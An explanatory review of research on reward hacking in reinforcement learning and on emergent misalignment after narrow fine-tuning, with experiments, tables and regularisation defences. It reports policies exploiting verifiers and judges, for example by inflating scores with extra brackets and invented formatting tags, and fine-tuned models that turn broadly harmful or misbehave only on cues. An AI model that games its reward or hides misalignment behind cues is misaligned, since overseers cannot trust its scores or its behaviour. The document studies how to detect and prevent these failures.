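Imagine 64 multiplication problems on which a model passes the verifier 60% of the time, and suppose it gives the wrong answer 47 equally often on each. On a problem where the verifier accepts 47, that answer scores 0.4 above average. Where the verifier rejects it, it scores 0.6 below. If the pushes simply add up and 8 problems accept it, the total is

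$$8\times0.4-56\times0.6=-30.4$$

and the model gives the answer less often everywhere, including on the 8 problems that reward it. If 48 problems accept it, the total is +9.6 and the answer spreads. The break-even point is where the fraction of problems accepting the answer equals the pass rate. Since the pass rate rises during training, a mistake can spread at first and shrink later.

In a real network, the pushes also depend on how often the model gives the answer on each problem and how similar the gradients are. Li and colleagues derive a version of the formula that includes both. Averaged over prompts, it correctly predicted the direction of influence between prompts in 93% of the cases they checked, compared with 71% for the simple version. For individual prompts, the figures were 70% and 53%. The effects the formula omits were about as large as the one it describes, so it is a guide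 to direction only.

### Single-digit multiplication

To test this, they trained a transformer with about 102,000 parameters to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9. There are 64 such problems and 100 possible two-digit responses, few enough to calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's error rate constant. Supervised training had already taught the model to give these wrong answers occasionally.

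The table gives averages over ten runs, without a KL penalty.

| | Hack fraction | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| A different wrong answer on each problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| The same wrong answer on all 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Isolated mistakes were clearly suppressed, but it is less certain that the hack fraction increased for the shared mistake. Only five of the ten runs in the last row finished with a higher hack fraction than they started with, and the final fractions ranged from 2% to 56%. The increase was clear at a higher learning rate. The next table gives the change in hack fraction in percentage points.

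| Learning rate | Different wrong answers | Same wrong answer | Verifier's reward, same wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 | 1.000 |

The learning rate acts here as an implicit regulariser against the exploit. Three settings reached a perfect reward but left very different amounts of cheating, so a developer who tuned the learning rate for reward alone would have no reason to avoid the worst one. Li and colleagues chose the smallest rate that came within 0.001 of the best reward, a sensible rule for anyone who cannot measure the true reward.

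Weight sharing caused the difference between the two kinds of mistake. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the hack fraction fell by 9 points and accuracy reached 95.9%, even though the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem. With GRPO, which samples responses instead of using exact probabilities, the shared-weight network's hack fraction rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem. It began to rise once that answer was accepted on about 27% of problems.

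The KL penalty brought training closer to the ideal filter, as the theory predicts, and this made the model worse when each problem had a different wrong answer. At a penalty strength of 0.3, the hack fraction returned to its starting value and accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 82.1%. Because the mix of right and wrong answers among those accepted stayed the same as at the start, about 13% of accepted answers were still wrong, which limits accuracy to about 87% even if the model never gives a rejected answer. The penalty would help where training without it makes this mix worse.

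These results also bear on how to repair a verifier. In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong answers on each problem, one that was the same for every problem and one that differed between problems. Removing either kind eliminated 64 errors, but accuracy after training was 98.7% when the shared answer was removed and 90.9% when the separate ones were. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have missed the problem.

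Whether a mistake spreads depends on both how widely the verifier accepts it and where the model tends to make it. In a further test, the starting model gave one wrong answer about equally often on all problems, and training suppressed that answer whenever the verifier accepted it on half the problems or fewer. In the main experiment, the model had learned to give each wrong answer mostly on problems where the verifier accepted it, so there were fewer rejections to suppress it.

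Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why studies of larger models disagree. They cite Chuyifei Zhang's work on leaky test suites for code, where trained models wrote wrong programs that the original model already produced, and work by Khalifa and colleagues, where reinforcement learning amplified hacking. The errors in Zhang's test suites differ from task to task, whereas the hack in the other study edits the test file and works on every task. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured the relevant quantities in those models. The multiplication experiment is also artificial, because its wrong answers were planted and a shared mistake was always the same two digits. In a language model, a shared mistake might be a faulty way of reasoning that produces different text each time.

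### From flat maxima to accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues propose to replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the gradient. Their idea is that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward, where a slightly different response would score much lower. A judge might, for example, reward a wrong answer only when it has particular formatting. If $J$ is the average proxy reward, training maximises

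$$J-\gamma\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The argument that this makes the proxy more accurate has four steps, each with its own assumption:

1. A penalty on the gradient steers training to flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely lower the proxy reward. This assumes that the link between gradient penalties and flatness in supervised learning carries over to reinforcement learning.
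2. At a flat maximum, small changes to the response barely lower the proxy reward either. For this step, responses are points in a continuous space, and the policy is a normal distribution with a fixed spread around an average response. Small changes to the weights must be able to shift that average in every direction.
3. Similar responses then rarely get very different proxy scores. This requires the slope of the proxy reward to change gradually from one response to the next.
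4. If similar responses always have similar true rewards, a large difference between their proxy scores must be an error. Avoiding such pairs removes that source of error.

The last step comes with a bound. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most $a$, but the proxy scores differ by more than $K$ for a fraction $p$ of the pairs the policy produces. The loss that measures how well the proxy predicts preferences then exceeds its minimum by at least

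$$2\,p\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(a)\big)^2,\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With $a=0.5$ and $K=3$, the two values of $\sigma$ are 0.62 and 0.95. If a tenth of all pairs behave this way, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

The bound shows that narrow peaks imply errors, but flat regions can contain errors too. The second step gives only an upper limit on the size of the change in the response that flatness covers. A guarantee needs a lower limit, which depends on the direction in which changing the weights changes the response least.

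The argument is harder to apply to language models because text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance. Two solutions to a maths problem can differ by one digit and have opposite true rewards. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring distance by meaning instead of spelling. The theory is therefore best read as motivation for the method, and the evidence for using the method comes from the experiments.

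### Reference resets

The first experiments, by Ackermann and colleagues, used an indirect method called reference resets, which keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference policy with the current one, in this case every 200 steps. Liu and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for long training runs on reasoning.

If each stage reached its optimum, resets would be equivalent to a weaker penalty. The first stage multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{R/\beta}$, the second does so again, and after $k$ stages the result is

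$$\pi_0(x)\,e^{kR(x)/\beta}$$

which is the optimum for a single stage with strength $\beta/k$. Five stages at a strength of 0.3 should therefore match one stage at 0.06. In the experiment the proxy rewards were indeed similar after about 1,200 steps, but the true reward was much higher with resets. The path through parameter space evidently mattered as well as the optimum.

The task was to summarise Reddit posts. As in the gold-reward experiment, an 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward. The table gives the percentage of summaries that this model scored higher than a human-written one.

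| | Pythia, 1 billion | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| KL penalty with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Measurements during one run fit the flatness explanation. After each reset, the gradient jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the policy moved to a flatter region, and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own responses. Training longer between resets gave better results but took many more steps.

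These quantities moved together, but that does not prove that flatness caused the improvement. A moving reference also keeps the policy close to where the last stage ended, which is how Ackermann and colleagues explain why resets beat a KL penalty that weakens in stages. Changing the gradient penalty directly is a better test of whether flatness is the cause.

### Penalising the gradient directly

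The explicit method uses the two-gradient estimate described for flat minima, with three changes. It uses the same responses for both gradients instead of generating new ones at the shifted weights, shifts only the weights inside the transformer blocks, and clips both gradients. In small tests on the summarisation task, generating new responses or shifting all the weights usually gave worse results, but each setting had only one run.

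AlpacaFarm is a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for training the reward model and also judged the results, so its judgments stood in for the true reward. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer. The trained models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and all runs used early stopping.

| | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
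| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regulariser | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The gradient penalty did best at every size, though often by a small margin. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for the middle size, with a new reward model each time, it beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points in the three runs. Resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty with the most accurate of the three reward models, where there was less to exploit.

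The gradient penalty may not be better than resets on the summarisation task. In small tests of the penalty's design, the best result for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a fixed KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. Those tests may have used different settings or shorter training, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

The largest effects came from training against a judge. On GSM8K, the judge was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. It was given the problem, the correct solution and the policy's response, and rated correctness from 1 to 5. Without a regulariser, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had learned to inflate the judge's scores with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The table gives true accuracy in percent.

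| | Policy of 0.5 billion | Policy of 1.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge, no regulariser | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge, gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Rule-based check, gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without a regulariser, training against the judge destroyed nearly all of the larger policy's original ability. Both penalties prevented this. The gradient penalty was 12 points better than the KL penalty, but the comparison somewhat favours it because its runs used the better of two learning rates, while the KL runs had only one. Neither penalty's strength was tuned for this task. Each result for the larger policy also comes from a single run. Even with the gradient penalty, training against the judge produced a weaker model than training against the rule-based check, by 15 points for the smaller policy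 and 8 for the larger one.

The gradient grew during the collapse in the unregularised runs, which suggests that developers could monitor its size as a warning sign. They can measure it during training without knowing the true reward.

With rule-based checks, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points over no regulariser. The GSM8K reward gave up to 3 points for formatting and 2 for a correct answer, so a well-formatted wrong answer could earn more than half the available reward. Policies trained without a regulariser concentrated on the format, while those trained with the gradient penalty followed it slightly less closely and solved more problems. Increasing the weight on correctness would be a more direct remedy.

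On MATH, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 46.3% to 54.8% without a regulariser and to 57.6% with the gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the unregularised model hacked the reward by concentrating on easy questions. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy improved only on the easiest of five difficulty groups, from 87.0% to 87.9%. However, accuracy fell most in the second-easiest group, from 76.2% to 73.9%, while in the hardest it fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. This looks more like general deterioration than concentration on easy questions, and the gradient penalty may have helped simply by making training more stable.

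The gradient penalty adds little time to reinforcement learning because generating responses takes up most of each step. On MATH, generation took 7.4 seconds per step on eight GPUs, and the penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, making each step about 1% longer. The penalty can also make it possible to use a smaller judge. A small policy trained with the penalty and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge matched one trained without the penalty and with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and training took 84 minutes instead of 88.

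Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a proxy reward has flat but wrong maxima, the gradient penalty could favour them and cause reward hacking. A small gradient would then be falsely reassuring. They did not see this happen in their experiments and know of no proxy reward with such maxima.

The multiplication experiment suggests that an exploit that works on every prompt could be harder for the gradient penalty to prevent than one that depends on exact formatting. If a verifier accepts the same wrong answer on every prompt and the policy always gives it, every response in a group has the same reward. The gradient is then zero, and small changes to the weights hardly alter the policy's behaviour. The penalty has nothing to act on at that point, although it might still affect whether training gets there. Neither paper tested this case.

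Ackermann and colleagues say they were the first to apply gradient regularisation to this kind of training. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, and the multiplication network was tens of thousands of times smaller. Both are much smaller than frontier models, which might find exploits less fragile than extra brackets.

### Penalising only doubtful responses

Another approach keeps the KL penalty but applies it only where the reward is suspect. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generators. It defines an image's uncertainty as the share of the other images in its batch that it beats on the proxy reward, minus the average share it beats on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 10% and 20% on the others gets an uncertainty of 0.8. The KL penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. The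 method also resets the reference policy and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

One task rewarded legible text in images and the other rewarded correct objects and positions. The table gives the proxy reward for each task and the score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

| | Text: proxy | Text: HPSv3 | Objects: proxy | Objects: HPSv3 |
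| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective method | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective method kept nearly all of the gain in proxy reward and lost much less image quality than training without a penalty. But on the object task, quality fell below its starting level, while the ordinary KL penalty improved it. He et al. also report better results on several other measures, but two of these are the reward models used to choose which images to penalise.

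They found a simpler source of over-optimisation in GRPO itself. The original version divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so scores of 0.80 and 0.81 have the same effect on training as scores of 0 and 1. When the difference is mostly noise, training amplifies it. Removing the division slightly improved image quality in both tasks and barely reduced the proxy reward.

The selective penalty works only if the other reward models do not share the proxy's mistakes. If all three overrate the same kind of image, their rankings agree and the method does not penalise it. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) need no extra models. They train the reward model to discard information that does not help to predict preferences, then compare its internal representation of each response with those of responses from before reinforcement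 learning. Responses that exploited the reward were outliers, so the method penalises a response for its distance from the cluster of earlier responses, measured relative to how much that cluster varies in each direction. It does not restrict the probabilities of individual tokens.

A developer could also use the proportion of outliers to decide when to stop training. But this only works if exploits are outliers for the reward model. If annotators consistently preferred confident answers, a confident wrong answer might fall in the middle of the cluster.

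In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead repair a model after it has learned to exploit its reward. They infer a reward function from the differences between the model's responses before and after training, split it into interpretable features, and look for those that are unusually active in known examples of hacking. Further training then removes or penalises those features. They report that this greatly reduced hacking and kept capabilities within 3% of the original model's. The method needs examples of each exploit, so it gives less protection against unnoticed ones.

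## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Training can also go wrong when there is no reward to exploit and the model learns exactly the answers it is shown. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The resulting models also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this spread of harmful behaviour emergent misalignment.

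Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One set contained the same requests, answered with secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither set produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the answers imply malicious intent.

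GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions, but the researchers had chosen those questions for the interesting behaviour they produced. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

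### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model could fit the training data by writing insecure code and changing nothing else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, investigated why training does not produce this narrow solution. When they added a KL penalty on prompts unrelated to the harmful data, the model learned to give harmful answers only in the trained domain, which shows that a narrow solution exists.

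At equal parameter norm, the broad solution had a lower training loss than the narrow one. It was also more stable, since perturbing the weights raised its loss less. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that the narrow solution turned into the broad one after a little more training without the penalty.

A model with two weights shows how a small norm can favour the broad solution. Suppose fine-tuning can change a weight $g$, which affects answers on every subject, and a weight $f$, which affects only financial advice. Both changes start at zero. The model already has a strong internal feature for harmful advice in general, so $g$ has three times the effect of $f$:

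$$\text{harm in finance}=3g+f,\qquad \text{harm elsewhere}=3g$$

The training data demand a harm of 1 in finance and contain nothing about other subjects.

| Solution | $g$ | $f$ | Sum of squares | Harm in finance | Harm elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both solutions fit exactly, but the narrow one has ten times the sum of squares. If only $f$ could grow, and its size were limited to the length of the broad solution, it would reach 0.32 and leave two thirds of the harm unlearned. Every gradient step is a multiple of (3, 1), so gradient descent starting from zero ends at the broad solution.

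A penalty on changes elsewhere makes the narrow solution the only one with zero total loss. If the penalty is then removed before the fit is exact, 90% of the remaining improvement comes from the shared weight. Weight decay would move the weights further towards the broad solution. The narrow solution is the broad one plus a leftover part, (−0.3, 0.9), that has no effect on the training error, and decay gradually removes it. Removing such a leftover in grokking led to correct answers on new inputs, but here it would spread the harm.

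The weights in this example are changes from the starting model, so the solution that is closer to that model in parameter space behaves less like it. The same can happen in LoRA, the fine-tuning method in most of these experiments, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A preference for stable solutions could also favour the wrong solution, much as Ackermann and colleagues warned that reward maxima can be flat but wrong.

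Some evidence supports the example's assumption of a strong shared feature. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated domains of harmful training data share a small set of internal directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. Keeping these directions out of the model's activations during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and injecting them into the original model produced it. Spreading a fixed amount of harmful data over more domains made the misalignment worse, as one would expect if all the domains strengthen the same feature.

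Changing the learning-rate schedule does not seem to be enough to find the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate after lowering it. No run behaved clearly better at a similar or lower training loss. All the runs used one fine-tuning task, so other tasks might allow a better solution.

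### Defences during fine-tuning

Regularisers can rest on different assumptions about which solution is intended. Weight decay and methods that seek flat minima favour small or stable solutions, so they help when the intended solution has those properties. A KL penalty towards the original model assumes that the original model already behaves well wherever the penalty applies. The second assumption is more plausible for emergent misalignment, since the models had safety training before the harmful fine-tuning. The penalty can still hinder a customer who wants to teach the model something new.

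Kaczér and colleagues tested both the protection and the cost. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, using 5,400 examples each, and compared four defences:

- A KL penalty used the original model as the reference policy.
- A distance penalty called LDIFS kept the model's internal activations close to the original model's.
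- SafeLoRA, applied after training, projected parts of the low-rank correction onto the direction in which the original safety and instruction training had moved the weights.
- Interleaving mixed ordinary, harmless instruction data into the training set.

A later version of the paper added methods such as steering with a persona vector, which adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Adding the direction is meant to reduce how much training changes the weights to produce it.

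The table averages the results for the 7-billion-parameter model over the four harmful data sets. The third column shows how well the model learned the harmful task itself, so a high value means the defence did not prevent learning. The last column shows accuracy on a legitimate task, arithmetic with the meanings of + and × swapped. All values are percentages from single runs.

| | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained domain | Incoherent answers, general questions | Swapped arithmetic |
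| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 30.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Distance penalty on activations | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 29.4 |
| 5% ordinary data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 28.5 |
| 5% selected ordinary data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 36.1 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 34.9 |

Across the four data sets, the KL penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions by an average of 91.5%, and mixing in ordinary data cut them by an average of about 87%. SafeLoRA helped only slightly. The distance penalty had almost no effect on anything, including the harmful task. Making it a hundred times stronger hardly changed the results, so it was probably too weak throughout. Its lack of effect is therefore poor evidence against penalties on internal features in general.

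Kaczér and colleagues applied the KL penalty to the training data themselves, which helps explain why it interfered with learning. Soligo and colleagues had penalised changes on unrelated prompts, but this penalty discouraged change on the same prompts where the task required it. With + and × swapped, for example, 4 + 2 is 8, an answer to which the original model assigns a very low probability. The penalised model never learned the swapped operations, although it did well on ordinary arithmetic.

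The penalty reduced performance less on more realistic tasks. On questions about texts in Faroese, the penalised model scored 44.6%, compared with 41.6% without a defence. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a KL penalty of strength 0.1. At strength 1.0 it reached 61.3%, worse than before training. Steering with the persona vector did much more harm on GSM8K, reducing accuracy to 38.3% at the strength used in the table.

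No single KL strength suited all the data sets. At a strength of 0.03, the rate of misaligned answers after training on code fell from 4.0% to 0.5%, and the model learned the harmful task almost as well as before. At the same strength, the rate was still 18% after training on legal advice and 10% after training on medical advice. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would have to choose a strength without knowing how much change each customer's task needs.

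Ordinary data did not have this drawback in these tests, though adding more of it made answers less coherent. Using models already known to be misaligned to help select the examples largely solved that problem. Mixing in data requires fewer assumptions about the starting model than a KL penalty, because developers can choose examples of whatever behaviour they want to keep. But it protects only behaviour that the examples cover or that the model generalises to from them.

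### Penalties on selected features

A penalty that acts only on the change responsible for the harm should interfere less with learning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many more interpretable features, and proceeded as follows:

1. Compare the original model with a misaligned version and list the features whose activity changed most.
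2. Keep those that make the original model misaligned when strengthened and repair the misaligned model when reversed.
3. Fine-tune the original model again with a penalty on any movement of these features in the harmful direction. Movement the other way costs nothing.

The penalty, using 20 features found with bad financial advice, reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six domains. Performance on the trained tasks fell by 4%, and incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried the KL penalty in the same six domains, and it lowered performance on the trained tasks more for the same reduction in misalignment.

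*BLOCK-EM* needs a misaligned model to find the features, although features found in one domain worked in the others. With longer training, misalignment gradually returned over several epochs, even with a strong penalty. The evidence suggests that the model had learned to produce the same behaviour through other features in the same layer. Adding these to the penalised set kept misalignment lower. A penalty on a fixed list of features therefore has the same weakness as a reward rule against a known exploit, because optimisation can find an alternative it doesn't cover.

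*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a similar trade-off in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. After ordinary training, 29.6% of answers were misaligned.

| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 29.6 | 99.9 |
| KL penalty, strength 1 | 20.1 | 96.4 |
| KL penalty, strength 2 | 9.9 | 91.1 |
| KL penalty, strength 5 | 3.6 | 87.6 |
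| Penalty on one monitored direction | 6.5 | 99.9 |

The last method penalises only the larger fluctuations along an internal direction linked to the unwanted trait. Its misalignment rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, but it did not measurably reduce accuracy. The KL penalty could achieve a lower misalignment rate only by reducing task accuracy by about an eighth.

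### Stopping before the harm spreads

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. By this standard, only the two largest instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned in both runs. Three more were misaligned in one run.

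Small models can also become misaligned, although insecure code has only a weak effect on them. Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 20 to 26% after training on harmful legal, medical or security advice.

In the runs that did show emergent misalignment, the models usually learned most of the coding task first. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps and picked the last version whose alignment was not significantly worse than that of its secure-code counterpart. On average, these versions had learned 93% of the task. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this version came after 8 of 40 steps and had learned 93% of the task in one run and all of it in the other. In one run of Qwen3-235B, it had learned only 75%. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions were not available, cutting the learning rate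 to 3% of the usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

The order of events resembles grokking, but the late change is unwanted. Ordinary early stopping would not detect it, because the held-out examples come from the same task as the fine-tuning data. Schreiber and Goldstein's method works only because it also tests the model on unrelated subjects, and a developer has to know roughly which kinds of harm to test for.

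The safe window may also be less distinct than the averages suggest. With 720 answers per model, a real difference could fail to reach statistical significance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that in most of their experiments misalignment rose gradually as the training loss fell, with no clear starting point. If so, stopping early reduces the harm but also loses some of the learning, and weakening a KL penalty has the opposite effect.

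### Misalignment that needs a cue

A model that passes tests on unrelated questions may still show the broad behaviour on certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, mixing in just 10% ordinary data kept misaligned answers below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data.

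| Insecure code in training data | GPT-4o, with cue | GPT-4.1, with cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Reducing the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment when the cue was present. A cue can also be a topic rather than a format. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

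The control set with a legitimate purpose had a similar problem. GPT-4.1 trained on it behaved well on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o did so 0.3% of the time.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data afterwards worked better than mixing it into the narrow fine-tuning set. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then fine-tuned on 10,000 helpful examples gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python cue, still about ten times its rate without the cue.

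These results make it less certain that ordinary data worked in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, because general questions may miss misalignment that depends on a cue. A KL penalty on unrelated prompts could also leave such misalignment in place. The penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the prompts it covers, but it might not cover a question about a fishing trip, which is not part of a training task on poisonous fish recipes but is not clearly unrelated to it either.
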